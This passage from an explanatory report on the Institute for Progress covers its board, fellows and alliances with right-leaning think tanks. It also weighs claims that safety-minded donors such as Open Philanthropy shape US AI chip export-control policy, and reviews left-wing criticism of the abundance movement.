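The institute's three outside board members come from different parts of the policy world. Dan Correa leads the Federation of American Scientists, which has published many of its own plans for science and energy policy. Zachary Graves leads the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank on the right. Tamara Winter runs Stripe Press, which publishes books about progress and technology.

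Its fellows are similarly varied, so its work on chips and permitting draws on people with quite different reasons for caring about government. Miles Brundage studied AI policy and safety at OpenAI before becoming an independent researcher, and Saif Khan worked on technology and export controls in the Biden administration. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has criticized how much procedure American agencies must follow.

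FAI and the institute made many of the same requests in their 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan. The two were already close, with Graves on the board, so their agreement is weaker evidence of broad support than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) also supports some government oversight of AI, so it is not simply a deregulatory group. In its submission, FAI asked Trump to restore part of Biden's AI order in a modified form, which would have required companies to give the government information about models that significantly advanced the state of the art. It also wanted a center attached to the National Security Council to monitor advanced AI around the clock.

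### Two alliances with the right

In May 2025 the institute published *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a book of policy proposals, with the Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass and the New American Industrial Alliance (NAIA) Foundation. American Compass is a conservative think tank that favors tariffs and more support for manufacturing. The NAIA Foundation promotes rebuilding American industry.

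Seven of the 27 chapters had authors from the institute, including Fist on Special Compute Zones, Burga on conditional export controls, Neufeld on recruiting foreign scientists and Watney on X-Labs. Other chapters covered taxes, shipbuilding, drug supplies and hypersonic weapons tests.

The partners disagree on some issues. Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, wants less immigration than the institute does. No chapter is about the H-1B visa, and Neufeld's chapter concerns a small number of top scientists, whom even many restrictionists want to admit. The coalition was possible partly because each group could leave out its most divisive ideas.

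The book helped the institute present its proposals to a Republican government as part of a plan to compete with China. Statements supporting the general cause came from two Republican senators, Democratic congressman Jake Auchincloss, and executives from the defense company Anduril and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The editors noted that these statements did not endorse any particular proposal, so they are poor evidence of support for chip controls.

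In June 2026 the institute and FAI organized an open letter asking Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Before making a requested sequence, a seller would check whether it came from a dangerous pathogen. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed, according to the institute's newsletter, and *The Wall Street Journal*, *Wired* and *Fortune* covered the letter.

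The letter shows that the institute will support a legal mandate on private companies when the danger is specific and the check is fairly cheap. It was also easy for AI executives to sign, because DNA suppliers would do the screening and bear most of the cost. Their support is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a similar mandate on their own models.

### Whether safety donors steer chip policy

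In 2025 Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. According to *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*, Nvidia portrayed the idea as the work of "A.I. doomers", a label for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Many of the people it meant had ties to effective altruism. Nvidia had a strong reason to oppose the bill, since the company could have made up to $50 billion in a year from selling AI chips to China.

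The Washington Examiner made this criticism in more detail in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government and started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. One Horizon fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act. Others worked on export controls at BIS and for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight said it was improper for fellows to work on policies that their funding organization had an interest in.

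Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the offices hosting its fellows direct their work. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Banks's office did not say whether its fellow had helped with the bill, so the article shows that Horizon had a fellow in the office but not that the fellow influenced the bill.

Open Philanthropy, a donor to the Institute for Progress, has funded work on chip controls elsewhere. In May 2025 it funded an Institute for Security and Technology project on enforcing those controls (*IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*, 2025). It also gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research center whose staff worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, according to the Washington Examiner's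 *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The Examiner did not accuse the Institute for Progress of anything.

The institute's own grants came from a different program, for innovation policy, and the first was mainly for work on visas and science. This is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy founded the institute to restrict chips. But later general-support grants could have paid for the chip reports, so the grants' labels don't rule out donor influence on those reports.

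Agreement among think tanks that share a donor is also weaker evidence, because their opinions are not fully independent. IAPS and CNAS, which reached conclusions about chip sales similar to the institute's, had both received Open Philanthropy money by 2023 and were coordinating with each other, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Anyone can still check the institute's assumptions about Huawei's output or Nvidia's prices without knowing who paid for the reports.

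Many people, including conservatives, also support chip controls on China for reasons unrelated to effective altruism or the belief that AI could kill everyone. Banks called the GAIN AI Act an "America First amendment" that would keep American chips from being used against Americans. David Feith, who served in Trump's first administration, used the institute's estimates in an argument about Chinese military and economic power.

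Nvidia's money may influence the debate as well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described widespread fear among think tank staff that Nvidia would retaliate against people who published work it disliked. He reported rumors of attempts to get people fired and of hostile press stories, but had found no proof of wrongdoing. The fear could still discourage research, but it is no reason to accept everything Nvidia's critics publish.

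AI companies have a stake on the other side. Anthropic supports strict controls and competes with Chinese developers, though its interest in the policy doesn't make the policy wrong. The American Prospect pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The marriage makes it harder to describe Open Philanthropy as a donor with no connection to the industry.

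### Security and industrial policy

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay on American technology policy, criticized chip controls on different grounds. It argued that Biden had used rivalry with China to justify expensive support for domestic industry, "collapsing the distinction between economic interest and national security". On this view, chip controls partly serve to protect American companies' position in the world market. The essay also argued that the controls had failed, because DeepSeek had either built its model without American chips, and so did not need them, or used smuggled chips that the controls had not stopped.

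The institute is open about its interest in industrial policy. The 2025 playbook has the term in its title, and a retired general endorsed it as "the bold industrial policy America needs". Its foreword also argued that government should decide which technologies matter most to the country. The criticism is therefore fair as a description, but it doesn't prove that the security concerns are false. Chip controls can help American AI developers and also slow Chinese military research.

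The argument fits Nvidia's case somewhat poorly, since a policy meant only to enrich American companies would be unlikely to stop Nvidia, the largest chip designer, from selling to one of its largest markets. The policy benefits other American companies, such as AI developers that want more chips and weaker Chinese competitors.

The dilemma about DeepSeek is less convincing, because a control can raise costs and limit quantity without stopping every chip or every good model.

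### Criticism from the left

Left-wing critics mostly see the institute as part of the "abundance" movement, which wants government to make it easier to build housing, energy projects and infrastructure. The institute co-hosted the movement's conference in October 2024. That November, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on government, wrote in The American Prospect that the institute had "a bevy of corporate ties".

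The article listed $110,000 that the institute received from FAI in 2022, the founders' time at the Mercatus Center, and money from Emergent Ventures, which began with a grant from the investor Peter Thiel. It also listed Patrick Collison, Bankman-Fried and Schmidt Futures, the charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as past or present donors.

These connections are real, but none is a corporate donation, so the article does not contradict the institute's policy on donors. Gyauch-Lewis's claim that the institute is "extremely pro-crypto" is much weaker. It is based on remarks by the two founders, such as a suggestion to pay unemployment benefits through crypto wallets, and cryptocurrency is not one of the institute's five areas of work.

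Gyauch-Lewis also said that abundance advocates often defer to large technology companies. That description fits the institute's permitting proposals fairly well, since they would benefit companies that build data centers, but it doesn't fit the institute's work on chips, which Nvidia has strongly opposed.

The article argued more generally that skipping approvals speeds up construction but can create problems that the next generation has to fix. Gyauch-Lewis warned that the country might never get a lost regulation back. The institute usually replies that it would change only procedures, but parts of its 2025 plan for compute zones go beyond procedure.

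In 2025 the Revolving Door Project and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, published a report arguing that the abundance agenda ignores the main causes of inequality and helps corporations gain more power. That September, the Revolving Door Project's *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025) criticized the agenda's supporters for being "comfortable sharing a political movement and a stage" with groups funded by technology billionaires, oil money and Trump supporters. The playbook is a good example of such an alliance.

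The Nation (2025) argued that the abundance movement's political purpose was to weaken the left within the Democratic Party and turn public anger away from the rich and toward regulation. It rejected the milder complaint that abundance is "a dry, technocratic exercise with no political core". Its evidence for this purpose was a statement by one advocate of abundance, not by the institute. The institute calls itself nonpartisan and has no obvious reason to care which wing of the Democratic Party wins.

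In answer to the charge that it avoids conflict, the institute could point to its opposition to Nvidia and the White House on chips, and to Trump's H-1B fees. It also sometimes specifies in its reports who should pay, as when it asked Congress to end a tax break for employers of foreign graduates. But critics are right that its methods favor certain questions. Staff look for neglected issues and for changes that agencies can make quietly. Disputes about who should hold power over AI companies fit neither criterion, because they are public and already get attention.
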